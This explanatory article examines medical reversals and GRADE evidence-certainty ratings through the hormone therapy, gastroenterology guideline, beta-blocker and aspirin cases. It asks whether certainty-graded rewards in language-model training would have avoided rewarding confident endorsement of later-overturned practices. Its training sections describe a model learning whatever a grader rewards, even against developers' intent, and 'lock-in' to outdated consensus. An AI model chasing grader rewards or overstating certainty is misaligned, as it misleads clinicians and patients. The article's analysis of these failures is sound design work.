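# Testing certainty-graded scoring against past medical reversals

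## What are medical reversals, certainty ratings and certainty-graded scoring?

A medical reversal happens when a later and better trial shows that a practice doctors already use is no better than doing less or than an earlier standard. Hormone therapy to prevent heart disease is probably the best-known case. Prescriptions of menopausal hormones in the United States rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, partly because the drugs relieve symptoms such as hot flashes and partly because doctors expected them to protect the heart. Observational studies, in which researchers follow people who chose their own treatment, supported that expectation by showing 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease among users, and trials had shown favorable changes in blood lipids. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research program, then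 randomly assigned 16,608 mostly healthy women to estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported a hazard ratio of 1.29 for coronary heart disease, which means that women on hormones developed the disease at a rate about 29% higher than women on placebo, or seven extra cases per 10,000 women per year.

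The trial was stronger evidence against a benefit to the heart than for a harm. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 1.63 before any correction for repeated interim analyses, so the harm could be very small, but a 40% reduction is far outside that range. The monitoring board recommended stopping the trial because of breast cancer and the overall balance of harms, and the heart result alone would not have stopped it. A parallel trial of estrogen without progestin found no significant increase in heart disease, and *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* describes a "timing hypothesis" that women who start hormones close to menopause may face a different risk. The 2002 reversal applied to only one use of one hormone combination, and doctors still prescribe hormones for menopausal symptoms.

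### Reversal and replacement

Prasad, Gall and Cifu's 2011 definition of a medical reversal, which appears in The Incidental Economist's *How much of what doctors do is wrong?*, requires a contradictory new trial to improve on earlier ones in design, statistical power or choice of controls.

Replacing a treatment that works with a better one is not a reversal either. *Medical Debates and Medical Reversal* (Cifu and Prasad, 2015) points out that in a reversal, the practice gives way to something older and less intensive, or to no treatment at all. An antibiotic replaced by a stronger one worked all the time it was in use, whereas stents for narrowed kidney arteries, which Prasad (2011) lists among the reversals, were ineffective for many of the patients who received them. If a grader gave full marks to the answer "this works", that answer remains true after a replacement and only needs an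 addition, but a reversal shows that it was already false when it was graded.

### How GRADE rates certainty

If a reversal was foreseeable, the warning was probably in the quality of the evidence. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely used system for judging that quality. An informal group of methodologists began work on it in 2000. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organizations now use or endorse it. The group defines certainty of evidence as the certainty that a true effect lies on one side of a threshold, or within a range. Older texts call this quality or strength of evidence.

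Raters fix a question and a list of outcomes, then rate the evidence for each outcome separately. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots in the deep veins is rated high, and the evidence for clots in surface veins is rated moderate. The evidence for swollen legs is rated low because nobody had validated the swelling scale and the people scoring it knew who wore stockings. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, a panel that needs a single overall rating usually takes the lowest among the outcomes critical to the decision.

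Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty. Evidence from observational studies starts at low, because people who choose a treatment often differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment can't fully account for (researchers call this residual confounding). Raters who assess observational studies with ROBINS-I, a tool that examines confounding directly, may start at high, but they should then normally take off two levels for that confounding, which brings the rating down to low.

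From the starting level, raters can move down for five reasons. Each usually costs one level, and a very serious problem costs two.

- **Risk of bias.** The studies have flaws in design or conduct. For surgery on slipped discs, Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues describe a single trial with poorly concealed allocation, in which the surgeons, who knew the treatment, rated the results crudely. That is worth two levels.
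- **Inconsistency.** Results differ widely from study to study and nobody can explain the difference.
- **Indirectness.** The studies cover different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question. A trial that measures cholesterol is indirect evidence about heart attacks.
- **Imprecision.** There are too few patients or events, so the confidence interval is wide.
- **Publication bias.** Unfavorable studies probably exist but never reached print.

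*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates publication bias with a check of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published with their results presented as positive.

Whether raters lower a certainty rating for imprecision depends on the exact claim they are rating. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of steroids for pneumonia. Pooled trials showed 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the claim is that steroids save any lives at all, the whole interval supports it and the rating doesn't change. If the claim is that they save at least 10 lives per 1,000, the same interval includes values below 10, so raters lower the rating one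 level.

Raters can also raise a rating, though in practice they do this almost only for observational studies. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can raise it one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it two, since confounding rarely produces effects that large. Studies of sudden infant death found odds about 4.5 times higher for babies placed on their fronts, which Guyatt, Wang and colleagues consider worth one level. A dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment goes with more of the effect, can also raise the rating. Such a gradient can mislead, though. Several studies found one between coffee and pancreatic cancer, but the real cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. Full GRADE also lets raters move up when every plausible bias would have shrunk an effect that researchers still observed, or would have produced a spurious effect where they observed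 none. The simplified 2025 version leaves this reason out.

The procedure assigns one of four levels. Two wordings of what each level means are in use. The left-hand wording below follows Remembryo's *Quality of evidence*, a plain-language summary. The right-hand wording is older, but reviews such as *The clinical value of acupuncture combined with Wenjing decoction* still use it.

| Level | Claim about the estimate | Older claim about future research |
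|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is similar to the estimate, with a lot of confidence | Unlikely to change confidence in the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close | May have an important impact |
| Low | The true effect might be markedly different | Very likely to have an important impact |
| Very low | The true effect is probably markedly different | Any estimate is very uncertain |

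The right-hand column can be checked against history. Nobody can observe a true effect directly, so Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, use stability instead, meaning whether an estimate holds up as new studies arrive. This substitute is reasonable but imperfect, because observational studies that share a bias can agree with one another for decades. As late as 1998, a pooled analysis of the hormone studies put the relative risk of heart disease at 0.66 for women on the combined treatment. Four years later, the randomized trial pointed toward a higher risk.

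A low rating means that a treatment might fail, but it doesn't predict that it will. Plenty of treatments with low ratings presumably work, so a rater who gave a low rating to a practice that later failed was only warning that it might.

### Certainty is one scale and strength of recommendation is another

After rating the evidence, guideline panels recommend what clinicians should do. A GRADE recommendation is for or against a treatment, and it is either strong or weak (many panels now say "conditional" instead of "weak"). The American Heart Association's *GRADE Terminology for Strength of Recommendation and Criteria for Evidence Certainty Assessment* uses "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for weak ones.

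The strength of a recommendation doesn't always match the certainty of the evidence, and *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) gives examples in both directions. High-certainty trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months in one type of advanced lung cancer. But the treatment is harsh, and patients will differ on whether the extra months are worth it, so a panel may well make only a weak recommendation. No randomized trial has compared rapid with slower antibiotic treatment for sepsis, and the observational evidence is rated as low certainty. A panel would still very likely make a strong recommendation for rapid treatment, because the benefits so clearly outweigh the downsides for most patients.

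Strong recommendations on weak evidence are supposed to be rare. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) reserves strong recommendations for high or moderate certainty except in special circumstances. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes five such circumstances, in all of which a panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. Panels don't always follow this guidance. World Health Organization panelists interviewed for *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* cited political considerations and a worry that clinicians would ignore conditional recommendations. So a strong recommendation doesn't reliably indicate strong evidence, and a grader who infers certainty from a recommendation's strength will sometimes reward confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

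Older grading systems make this harder because many of them combined the two judgments. A typical older scheme of "levels of evidence" ranks studies by design, with several randomized trials at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. These levels correspond only roughly to GRADE ratings. Evidence from several small, flawed trials could have the top level but be rated moderate or low under GRADE, while an observational finding with a very large effect could be rated higher than its old level. Anyone using ratings from before GRADE has to either re-rate the evidence or accept some error in converting them.

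### Scoring the same answer in two ways

A language model is a program that writes text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, they give the model questions, have it write several answers to each, and have a grader score every answer. The grader can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. With enough repetition, the model learns to do whatever the grader rewards, whether or not the developers intended it.

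Most medical questions don't come with an answer key, as mathematics problems do, because the trial that would settle a question may be ten years away. Consensus-matched scoring uses the currently accepted conclusion as a convenient key and gives credit for agreeing with it. Certainty-graded scoring gives credit for stating how certain the evidence is at the time.

Suppose a grader at the end of 1997 is marking this answer: "Hormone therapy cuts a healthy woman's risk of heart disease by nearly half, and doctors should offer it after menopause." Under consensus-matched scoring, the grader compares the answer with accepted practice, sees that they agree, and gives full marks. A more careful answer would earn nothing extra, and might lose marks if the grader mistook its caution for a refusal to commit.

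Under certainty-graded scoring, the grader first decides what certainty the 1997 evidence warrants. The heart disease findings came from observational studies, so they start at low certainty. Moving up for a large effect requires a relative risk below 0.5, and the reported 40% to 50% reduction is a relative risk of 0.5 to 0.6. The existing trials had measured lipids, so their evidence is indirect. Low is therefore a defensible rating. The answer gets the direction of the evidence right but states it as settled fact, so it keeps some credit for direction and loses credit for certainty, by an amount that depends on the scoring formula. The advice to doctors belongs on a different scale, strength of recommendation, and the grader should mark it separately or not at all. A full-mark answer would have said that hormones may lower the risk, that the certainty is low because women who take them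 differ from women who don't, and that no randomized trial had yet tested the question in healthy women.

Anyone who knows what happened in 2002 can easily give that rating, but a rater in 1997 might have been impressed by how well the studies agreed.

Consensus-matched scoring may cause lock-in, where a model keeps endorsing a conclusion after evidence has overturned it because training rewarded the endorsement. For example, a model would show lock-in if it still defended an old practice when a 2002 trial that overturned it was in its training text or in the question. If the model's training text stopped in 1997 and the question didn't mention the trial, the model would only be out of date. People also keep defending contradicted claims. Retraction Watch's *So how often does medical consensus turn out to be wrong?* (2011) cites work by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis on contradicted medical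 claims. Counterarguments defending one prominent claim took a decade after the contradiction to become uncommon.

Certainty-graded scoring is supposed to help because a model that has learned to say "may, with low certainty" has less to unlearn when a trial contradicts a practice. It could fall short in two ways. If the evidence for a practice was rated high-certainty and the practice failed anyway, the graded reward would have trained the same misplaced confidence as the consensus reward. Certainty ratings also become outdated, so a grader using a 1997 list of ratings in 2003 would penalize correct answers.

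### Backtests, and two shares that are easy to confuse

A backtest is one way to find out how certainty-graded scoring would have performed. It applies the method to past cases using only what was known at the time, then compares the results with what happened later. A cutoff date separates the evidence that a rater or model may use from the later evidence used to check the results.

The cutoff date can change the exercise considerably. With a cutoff at the end of 1997, a rater of hormone therapy sees the observational studies and the lipid trials. With a cutoff at the end of 1998, the rater also sees the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study, a randomized trial in 2,763 women who already had heart disease. It found no overall protection and an apparent rise in risk during the first year. The trial had a stronger design but covered different patients, so the rater must decide how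 far it applies to healthy women. Some researchers at the time decided that it didn't apply to them, and suggested that any early harm was confined to women who were already ill.

A backtest of certainty ratings can measure two things. One is the share of practices overturned by later trials that had low ratings beforehand, P(low | overturned), which shows how often the ratings would have given a warning when one was needed. The other is the share of highly rated conclusions that later trials overturned, P(overturned | high), which shows how often a model trained to be confident in those conclusions would have been confidently wrong.

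The share of overturned conclusions that had low ratings and the share of low-rated conclusions that were overturned are not interchangeable, because the first depends heavily on how many conclusions had low ratings to begin with. Suppose later trials overturn 5% of conclusions with high ratings and 20% of those with low ones. In a field with 200 high and 800 low ratings, that makes 10 and 160 reversals, so 94% of the overturned conclusions had low ratings. In a field with 900 high and 100 low ratings, the same rates give 45 and 20 reversals, and the share falls to 31%, although the ratings are equally informative in both fields.

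A large first share may therefore mean only that raters give low ratings to nearly everything. Checking this also requires ratings of practices that survived, which lists of reversals exclude by design. For example, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez et al., 2019) identified 396 reversals. Even careful ratings of the earlier evidence for all 396 could not show how often highly rated practices are reversed.

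## Were practices later overturned rated as low certainty beforehand?

Some overturned practices were rated as low certainty beforehand and some weren't, but most have no rating on record. The large catalogues of medical reversals list the practice and the trial that overturned it, but not how certain anyone thought the evidence was before that trial. The fullest set of reversals with dated grades covers eleven recommendations from a single specialty. Four of the eleven rested on expert opinion, about the lowest grade possible, but randomized trials overturned only one of those four. Most of the recommendations that trials overturned had better initial grades.

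### What the catalogues record

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, the largest catalogue, covers 7,036 original articles from 2003 to 2017 in *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Of these, 3,017 reported a randomized trial of a medical practice. The paper excluded 1,373 trials because the practice was new and 1,229 because the results were inconclusive or favored the established practice, which left 415 tentative reversals. It then excluded 19 of these because a systematic review, a study that gathers and assesses all the trials on a question, contradicted them. Of the remaining 396, a systematic review confirmed 209 (53%) and was inconclusive for 109 (28%). The other 78 (20%) had no systematic review.

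For 187 of the 396 entries, no review confirms the label "reversal". This matters for a backtest because the label is the outcome that the earlier ratings are supposed to predict. The catalogue uses each trial team's own view of whether its result was positive, and a trial could count as negative just because its main outcome wasn't statistically significant. As a result, some entries look weakly supported. The reversal of zopiclone, a sleeping pill, comes from a trial with 16 people on the drug, 18 in cognitive behavioral therapy and 12 on placebo. The reversal of mammograms for women in their forties comes from a trial with about 161,000 women, but its relative risk of death from breast cancer was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.04. That interval is compatible with both a one-third reduction in deaths and no benefit, and the catalogue cites a Cochrane review that described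 the chance of benefit as small at best. But a careful rater would probably lower the certainty of this new evidence by one level for imprecision, and it seems unfair to hold the old ratings to a standard that the overturning trial doesn't meet.

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, had already done a similar exercise for *The New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010, and they also counted reaffirmed practices. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 reversed it, 138 reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive. Among articles with a clear result, established practices were reversed about as often as they were reaffirmed.

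Those odds don't apply to medicine in general. Researchers rarely spend money on a large trial of a practice that nobody doubts, so the practices that get tested are a biased selection. The share also moves a lot from one catalogue to another:

| Catalogue | Trials of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| *A comprehensive review* | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
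| Haslam and colleagues (three cancer journals, 2009–2018) | 495 | 64 | 13% |
| Qureshi (*New England Journal*, 2000–2016) | 611 | about 330 | 54% |

The cancer figures come from *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021), and the last row comes from *Evidence Reversal*, a master's thesis (Qureshi, 2017). Part of the gap between the two counts from *The New England Journal of Medicine* may come from their different denominators. Qureshi's analysis compares reversals with reaffirmations, and removing the 79 inconclusive articles from the 2013 count raises its reversal share from 40% to 51%. The rest of the spread presumably reflects differences in journals and coding decisions. A researcher who needs a base rate of reversal for a backtest can't simply take one from this table.

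None of these projects recorded how certain the evidence looked before the overturning trial. *A comprehensive review* coded the medical discipline, the country's income level, the type of intervention and the funding. Haslam and colleagues list as a limitation that they could not capture how strongly the practices had been recommended, and they note that some recommendations were strong and others weak. Qureshi applied GRADE to the 611 included trials, so those ratings describe the quality of the new evidence rather than the certainty of the earlier evidence.

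One reason for the gap is that many of these practices are older than GRADE, whose founders began work in 2000. The median cancer practice in Haslam and colleagues' list had been in use for at least nine years when a trial reversed it, and the oldest for fifty. Doctors adopted the pulmonary artery catheter, a tube threaded into the heart to measure pressures, in the 1970s, and German physicians were using compression bandages for blood clots in the late nineteenth century. Nobody in either period would have produced a certainty rating that a researcher could look up today.

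Some of the practices may never have appeared in a guideline. Peer reviewers of *A comprehensive review* asked whether its definition of reversal was too permissive, and suggested documenting that guidelines had recommended each practice before the trial. The authors replied that they had counted a practice as established if a guideline included it or if they could prove that people used it outside research. They conceded that this could mean anything from some use to near total use. The entry on wearable fitness trackers for weight loss, which were popular with the public, mentions no guideline that endorsed them.

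### What the earlier evidence looked like in single cases

The catalogue describes earlier support in prose, which gives some idea of what a rater would have seen. Four entries in *A comprehensive review* describe weaknesses in that support that fairly closely match the GRADE reasons for lowering a rating.

National stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs after a stroke, although few trials had studied stroke patients, a weakness that a rater would call indirectness. A later trial assigned about 2,500 stroke patients to stockings or no stockings. Clots appeared in 10% of patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without. Adverse events occurred in 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without.

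The same weakness shows up with antidepressants for people with dementia. Guidelines put mirtazapine among the first choices for depression at any age. In a trial of people with both depression and Alzheimer's disease, neither mirtazapine nor sertraline did better than placebo. According to the catalogue, depression in dementia may have a different mechanism. In principle, raters lower the certainty for this kind of difference.

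Several randomized trials had tested hip protectors, padded garments that absorb the impact of a fall, but their results were inconsistent. Several trials had also tested vitamin A for newborns in poor countries, and experts disagreed about it. The World Health Organization found the evidence insufficient for a recommendation, while an international group of vitamin A specialists supported giving it to infants under six months.

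These cases do not show that a competent rater would have given all of these practices a low rating beforehand. The printed examples were chosen to show a variety of practices, and anyone reading them now knows that the practices were overturned, which makes warning signs easier to see. The cases also include no comparison with practices that held up. Doctors use plenty of treatments in patients who differ from those in the trials, and many of those treatments turn out fine.

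Some definitions of a medical reversal require the earlier evidence to have been weak. *Medical reversals in healthcare*, a call for papers from BMC Medical Research Methodology, described a reversal as an innovation adopted "without sufficiently robust evidence" and later shown by trials to be ineffective or harmful. This excludes practices that had good evidence and failed anyway, so the answer to this section's question would be yes by definition. A backtest therefore has to identify reversals only by what the later trial found.

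Haslam and colleagues reason similarly. They infer that most of their 64 practices had little research behind them, because 41 had no meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of several studies). The lack of meta-analyses is suggestive, but a practice can have one good trial and no meta-analysis. They also give a counterexample, in which randomized evidence existed before adoption but was wrong. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration approved olaratumab, a drug for soft-tissue cancers, based on a small randomized trial, and thousands of patients received it. Results from a larger trial, reported in 2019, showed that the drug did not extend survival.

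### Eleven recommendations with their original grades

Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, started from guidelines, where a panel usually grades its advice, and looked for advice that the same society later withdrew. Twenty societies had published 1,022 guidelines between 1990 and 2019, and 129 topics had at least two versions of a guideline. They counted a reversal when the newest version recommended against something an earlier version had recommended, without replacing it with a new test or treatment. Two researchers searched by hand and found eleven reversals.

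Eleven reversals in 129 topics is about 9 per 100 topics. A guideline contains many recommendations, so the rate per recommendation is far lower.

The table shows what each society had published before the change, as Gholami and colleagues report it. It has eleven rows for ten practices because two societies separately recommended and then dropped the same drug.

| Practice | Society and year | Strength before | Evidence rating before | Evidence cited for the change |
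|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis | American College of Gastroenterology, 2010 | Class I | Level B (one randomized trial, or nonrandomized studies) | 9 trials, 2 meta-analyses (2018) |
| Pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis | European Association for the Study of the Liver, 2012 | Strong | Moderate | 4 trials (2018) |
| Isosorbide mononitrate to prevent a first bleed from swollen veins in the gullet | British Society of Gastroenterology, 2000 | Moderate | Strong | 1 trial (2015) |
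| Higher radiation doses for anal cancer | American Society of Colon and Rectal Surgeons, 2012 | Weak | Moderate | 1 trial, 1 single-arm study (2018) |
| Early thiopurines for Crohn's disease | European Crohn's and Colitis Organization, 2010 | Grade D | Level 5 (expert opinion or physiology) | 1 trial (2016) |
| Endoscopic removal of pancreatic stones right after shock-wave treatment | European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, 2012 | Grade B | Level 2+ (well-conducted observational studies) | 1 trial, 1 observational study (2018) |
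| Heparin in place of warfarin or dabigatran around endoscopy | Japan Gastroenterological Endoscopy Society, 2014 | Level B | None given | 1 trial, 2 meta-analyses, 2 observational studies (2018) |
| Pulmonary artery catheter in acute liver failure | American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases, 2005 | None given | Level III (expert opinion) | None (2011) |
| Antibiotics before endoscopy to prevent heart-valve infection | American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, 2003 | None given | Level C (expert opinion) | Another society's guideline (2008) |
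| Antibiotics before endoscopy for patients with new vascular grafts | American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, 2003 | None given | Level C (expert opinion) | A narrative review (2008) |
| Treating morbid obesity as a bar to liver transplantation | American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases, 2005 | None given | Level II-3 (time series or uncontrolled studies) | 1 observational study (2013) |

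Gholami and colleagues sort these reversals into three loose groups. In some cases, a society had relied on weak evidence that better studies overturned, as with thiopurines, drugs that suppress the immune system. In others, the society had relied on randomized trials that later trials contradicted, as with pentoxifylline and isosorbide mononitrate. In a few, practice changed in another specialty and gastroenterologists followed.

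Only seven of the eleven cases are medical reversals in the sense used so far, because no society cited a trial for the changes in the bottom four rows of the table. The obesity case also concerns patient selection rather than a treatment. The liver society first told surgeons to refuse a group of patients and later told them to refuse those patients less often.

Across all eleven rows, four recommendations rested on expert opinion, the lowest possible rating, but trials overturned only one of those four (early thiopurines). The other three are in the rows without a trial. Among the seven recommendations that trials overturned, two had a GRADE rating of moderate and one had the top rating on its scale.

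### How much the conversion matters

The other three of the seven don't translate directly into GRADE levels. The Japanese society printed no evidence rating for heparin, but its recommendation cited two observational studies and a review article, so a GRADE rater would probably start at low. The observational studies behind the pancreatic stone recommendation would also start at low. The American rating for pentoxifylline could mean either one randomized trial or some nonrandomized studies. Here it meant one trial, which GRADE could rate moderate or low depending on the trial's size and conduct.

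So how many of the seven had low certainty beforehand? Going by the printed ratings alone, one. With those conversions, three or four.

The surgeons' society rated the evidence for the radiation dose for anal cancer "moderate", which its scale allowed for exceptionally strong observational evidence. The evidence was a series of patients from a single hospital and a reanalysis of data from an old trial. Gholami and colleagues nevertheless grouped this case with those that had low-quality evidence. If their judgment is right, the count rises to four or five.

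A strict rater could go further in marking down the evidence for isosorbide mononitrate, which the British panel called strong. The two trials behind it had compared the drug with a beta-blocker, a type of drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure, and found no significant difference. That is fairly weak evidence that two drugs are equally good, especially if the trials are small. Neither trial compared isosorbide mononitrate with placebo, though the society wanted to give it to patients who could not take the beta-blocker. Someone rating the claim "this drug is better than nothing" in 2000 therefore had good grounds to mark the evidence down for indirectness, and perhaps for imprecision too. When researchers later compared the drug with placebo, it prevented neither bleeding nor deaths.

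The European pentoxifylline recommendation has a similar weakness. It was based on three trials that suggested the drug reduced hepatorenal syndrome, a form of kidney failure that occurs in severe liver disease. The society withdrew the recommendation six years later because trials showed no improvement in short-term survival. It had already cited one of those trials in support of the recommendation. That trial had favorable results on kidney failure and unfavorable ones on survival, and the panel first gave weight to the kidney results and later to the survival results. Under GRADE, raters judge each outcome separately because a trial's results can differ in this way.

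For the same seven recommendations, the share with low prior certainty can range from one in seven to nearly all, depending on how much freedom the rater has to depart from the printed grade. I'd guess a well-trained rater at the time would have found a share somewhere in the middle, but seven cases are too few to settle that, and anyone re-rating them now knows they were overturned, which could bias the ratings toward low certainty.

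Scoring an AI system against the printed grades is therefore a different proposal from scoring it against a reconstructed rating. Printed grades are dated and nobody can adjust them afterwards, but they also contain the panel's mistakes. A model rewarded in 2000 for calling the isosorbide mononitrate evidence strong would have learned the panel's confidence as well as its conclusion.

The pentoxifylline case also shows that certainty does not rise steadily as trials accumulate. The American college first recommended the drug on the basis of one trial, which had found lower mortality. By 2018 it could cite nine trials and a meta-analysis of ten studies that found no survival benefit, as well as a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found a short-term benefit, based on low-quality evidence. The college turned against the drug but rated the evidence for its new position low, so the reversal did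 not replace a weak conclusion with a firm one.

Gholami and colleagues say they have too few data to tell whether weakly supported recommendations are reversed more often. They report grades only for the recommendations that societies reversed. Without grades for those that survived, a high share of low ratings among the reversals would be little evidence that low-rated recommendations are reversed more often. Gholami and colleagues suggest that reversals are few because most recommendations in gastroenterology rest on weak evidence, and researchers may rarely test such recommendations in good trials. This makes the problem worse, because an untested recommendation can stay in a guideline whether or not the treatment works.

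Medical societies can also be slow to respond to evidence. Two randomized trials of the pulmonary artery catheter, one in high-risk surgical patients and one in patients with shock or lung failure, appeared in 2003. The liver society first suggested the catheter for acute liver failure in 2005 and called it rarely needed in 2011, without citing a study either time. Dating this reversal by the guideline would place it about eight years after the first relevant trials.

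### A larger sample with ratings attached

Ruchon's (2019) master's thesis at McGill University, *Medical reversals in primary health care*, is closer to the design needed to answer this question, because it includes ratings for trials that held up as well as for trials that didn't. It uses a database of short summaries that editors write for family doctors. Each summary covers one study, and the editors assign it a level of evidence from a scale developed at Oxford. Ruchon took 408 summaries of double-blind randomized trials from 2002 to 2005 and had pairs of physicians compare each conclusion with a current clinical reference in 2019.

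The physicians judged that 34 conclusions (8.3%) had been reversed, 360 had not, and 14 couldn't be resolved. Of the 34, 17 went from "works" to "doesn't work" and 17 went the other way. Only the first group, about 4% of the total, resembles a medical reversal. This is far below the 40% in *A decade of reversal*, but the two figures are compatible because Ruchon followed up trials of all kinds, while Prasad and colleagues looked only at trials that tested an established practice.

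Ruchon then tried several statistical models to see which features of a trial predicted reversal. The three best predictors were the level of evidence, the year, and the share of participants assigned to the treatment group.

This is mildly encouraging for certainty ratings, but I wouldn't put much weight on it. Ruchon doesn't either, and calls for a larger sample to confirm the result because this one had only 34 reversals. I see little reason for the share of participants in the treatment group to matter much, so its place in the top three suggests that the models may have fit some noise. The ratings also had little room to vary. Every study was a double-blind randomized trial, so a GRADE rater would have started all 408 at high certainty, and Ruchon merged the levels into two classes for the analysis. Each rating also describes a single trial rather than all the evidence on a question,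 as a GRADE rating does.

In the thesis, the paired physicians initially disagreed on 67 of the 408 summaries (16%), and 21 of the 34 final reversals were among those 67. So for most of the reversals, two doctors looking at the same material in 2019 did not at first agree that a reversal had happened. This problem will affect any backtest, because even a perfect rating system would look worse than it is if experts can't reliably label the outcome.

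### Strong advice on weak evidence

Under GRADE guidance, strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence should be exceptions, but panels have made many of them. In a 2014 study of World Health Organization guidelines that used GRADE, Paul Alexander and colleagues counted 289 strong recommendations, of which 160 (55%) rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of the 160 may well have been justified, for instance where a disease is usually fatal and the treatment is cheap and fairly safe, but readers of these guidelines could not assume that a strong recommendation was based on high-certainty evidence.

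The American college's pentoxifylline recommendation shows how this happens in an older grading system. The college put the drug in Class I, which covers treatments for which there is evidence "and/or general agreement" of benefit, so expert agreement alone is enough. A grader who converted Class I into high certainty would reward the model for matching consensus, which is not what the scoring scheme was meant to reward. The evidence level printed next to the class was B, which indicated more modest support.

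The mismatch can also go the other way, with the evidence rated higher than the recommendation. The surgeons' society made only a weak recommendation for higher radiation doses while rating the evidence moderate, and the British society made a moderate recommendation based on evidence it called strong. In the second case, a model that relied on the strength of the recommendation would have been more cautious than one that relied on the evidence rating, and caution would have been right. I doubt one case supports a general lesson, but it does mean that a backtest needs to record the two scales in separate columns, and that a developer can't fix the problem by picking whichever looks more cautious.

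Lock-in is most concerning when a strong recommendation is based on low-certainty evidence. Consensus-matched scoring would reward a model for telling doctors to use the treatment. Certainty-graded scoring would reward it for reporting that the panel strongly recommends the treatment but the evidence is weak. That answer would remain an accurate account of the time even if a trial later contradicted the recommendation. None of the seven gastroenterology recommendations overturned by trials is a clear example, because the two with the strongest wording had at least one randomized trial supporting them. The sample therefore can't show how often strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence are reversed.

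### When the earlier evidence came from trials

The use of beta-blockers in surgery is a better-documented case of confidence in a small amount of randomized evidence. In the late 1990s, two small randomized studies suggested that giving beta-blockers around the time of an operation protected high-risk patients from heart complications. cme30.eu's *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a University of Pennsylvania account of research by Mark Neuman and colleagues, reports that the American College of Physicians said one of the studies should change practice. In 2001 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality ranked the treatment second among practices for improving patient safety. The following year the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology called for wider use.

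The support weakened after about three years. Two larger retrospective studies in 2005 did not reproduce the benefit, and three randomized trials in 2005 and 2006 found no difference from placebo in patients who started the drugs before surgery. The cardiology societies downgraded their recommendation in 2006 and again in 2009. By 2013 the federal agency had left beta-blockers off its list of 22 encouraged safety practices.

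In 2001, a GRADE rater would have started the beta-blocker evidence at high certainty because it was randomized, then lowered it one level, possibly two, because two small studies can't give a precise estimate. Moderate seems like a fair rating, and low would have been defensible. The rater would have needed reasons to downgrade this evidence despite two encouraging trials and considerable official enthusiasm, whereas a rater of the 1997 hormone therapy evidence needed a reason to upgrade it.

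Neuman blames overconfidence in limited trial evidence, a real clinical need for something that would prevent heart complications, and political pressure on guideline writers to name best practices that officials could measure. Only the first concerns the evidence. The other two would raise the strength of a recommendation without changing the certainty of the evidence, so a grader who rated the two separately would have some protection against them. That protection fails if the same pressures lead a panel to rate the evidence too generously, and these sources contain little information on how often that happens.

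### When the patients changed

A recommendation can be withdrawn even when the earlier evidence wasn't wrong, as happened with aspirin. For decades many doctors advised healthy middle-aged people to take a low dose every day to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, still recommended this for people in their fifties with a raised risk of cardiovascular disease. In 2022 the panel advised against starting aspirin for this purpose at 60 or older, and left the choice to the individual for people aged 40 to 59 at raised risk.

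New trials in 2018 were a large part of the reason. One of them, ASCEND, assigned 15,480 people with diabetes and no known cardiovascular disease to aspirin or placebo. Over about seven years, 8.5% of the aspirin group and 9.6% of the placebo group had a serious vascular event, while 4.1% of the aspirin group and 3.2% of the placebo group had major bleeding. Per 1,000 people, that is 11 fewer vascular events and 9 more major bleeds with aspirin.

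Aspirin cut serious vascular events by about 12% in this trial, and a 2009 pooled analysis of six older trials had found about the same reduction. A rater who had expressed high certainty in that relative effect would not have needed to revise the rating. However, it had become doubtful whether the benefit outweighed the harm from bleeding.

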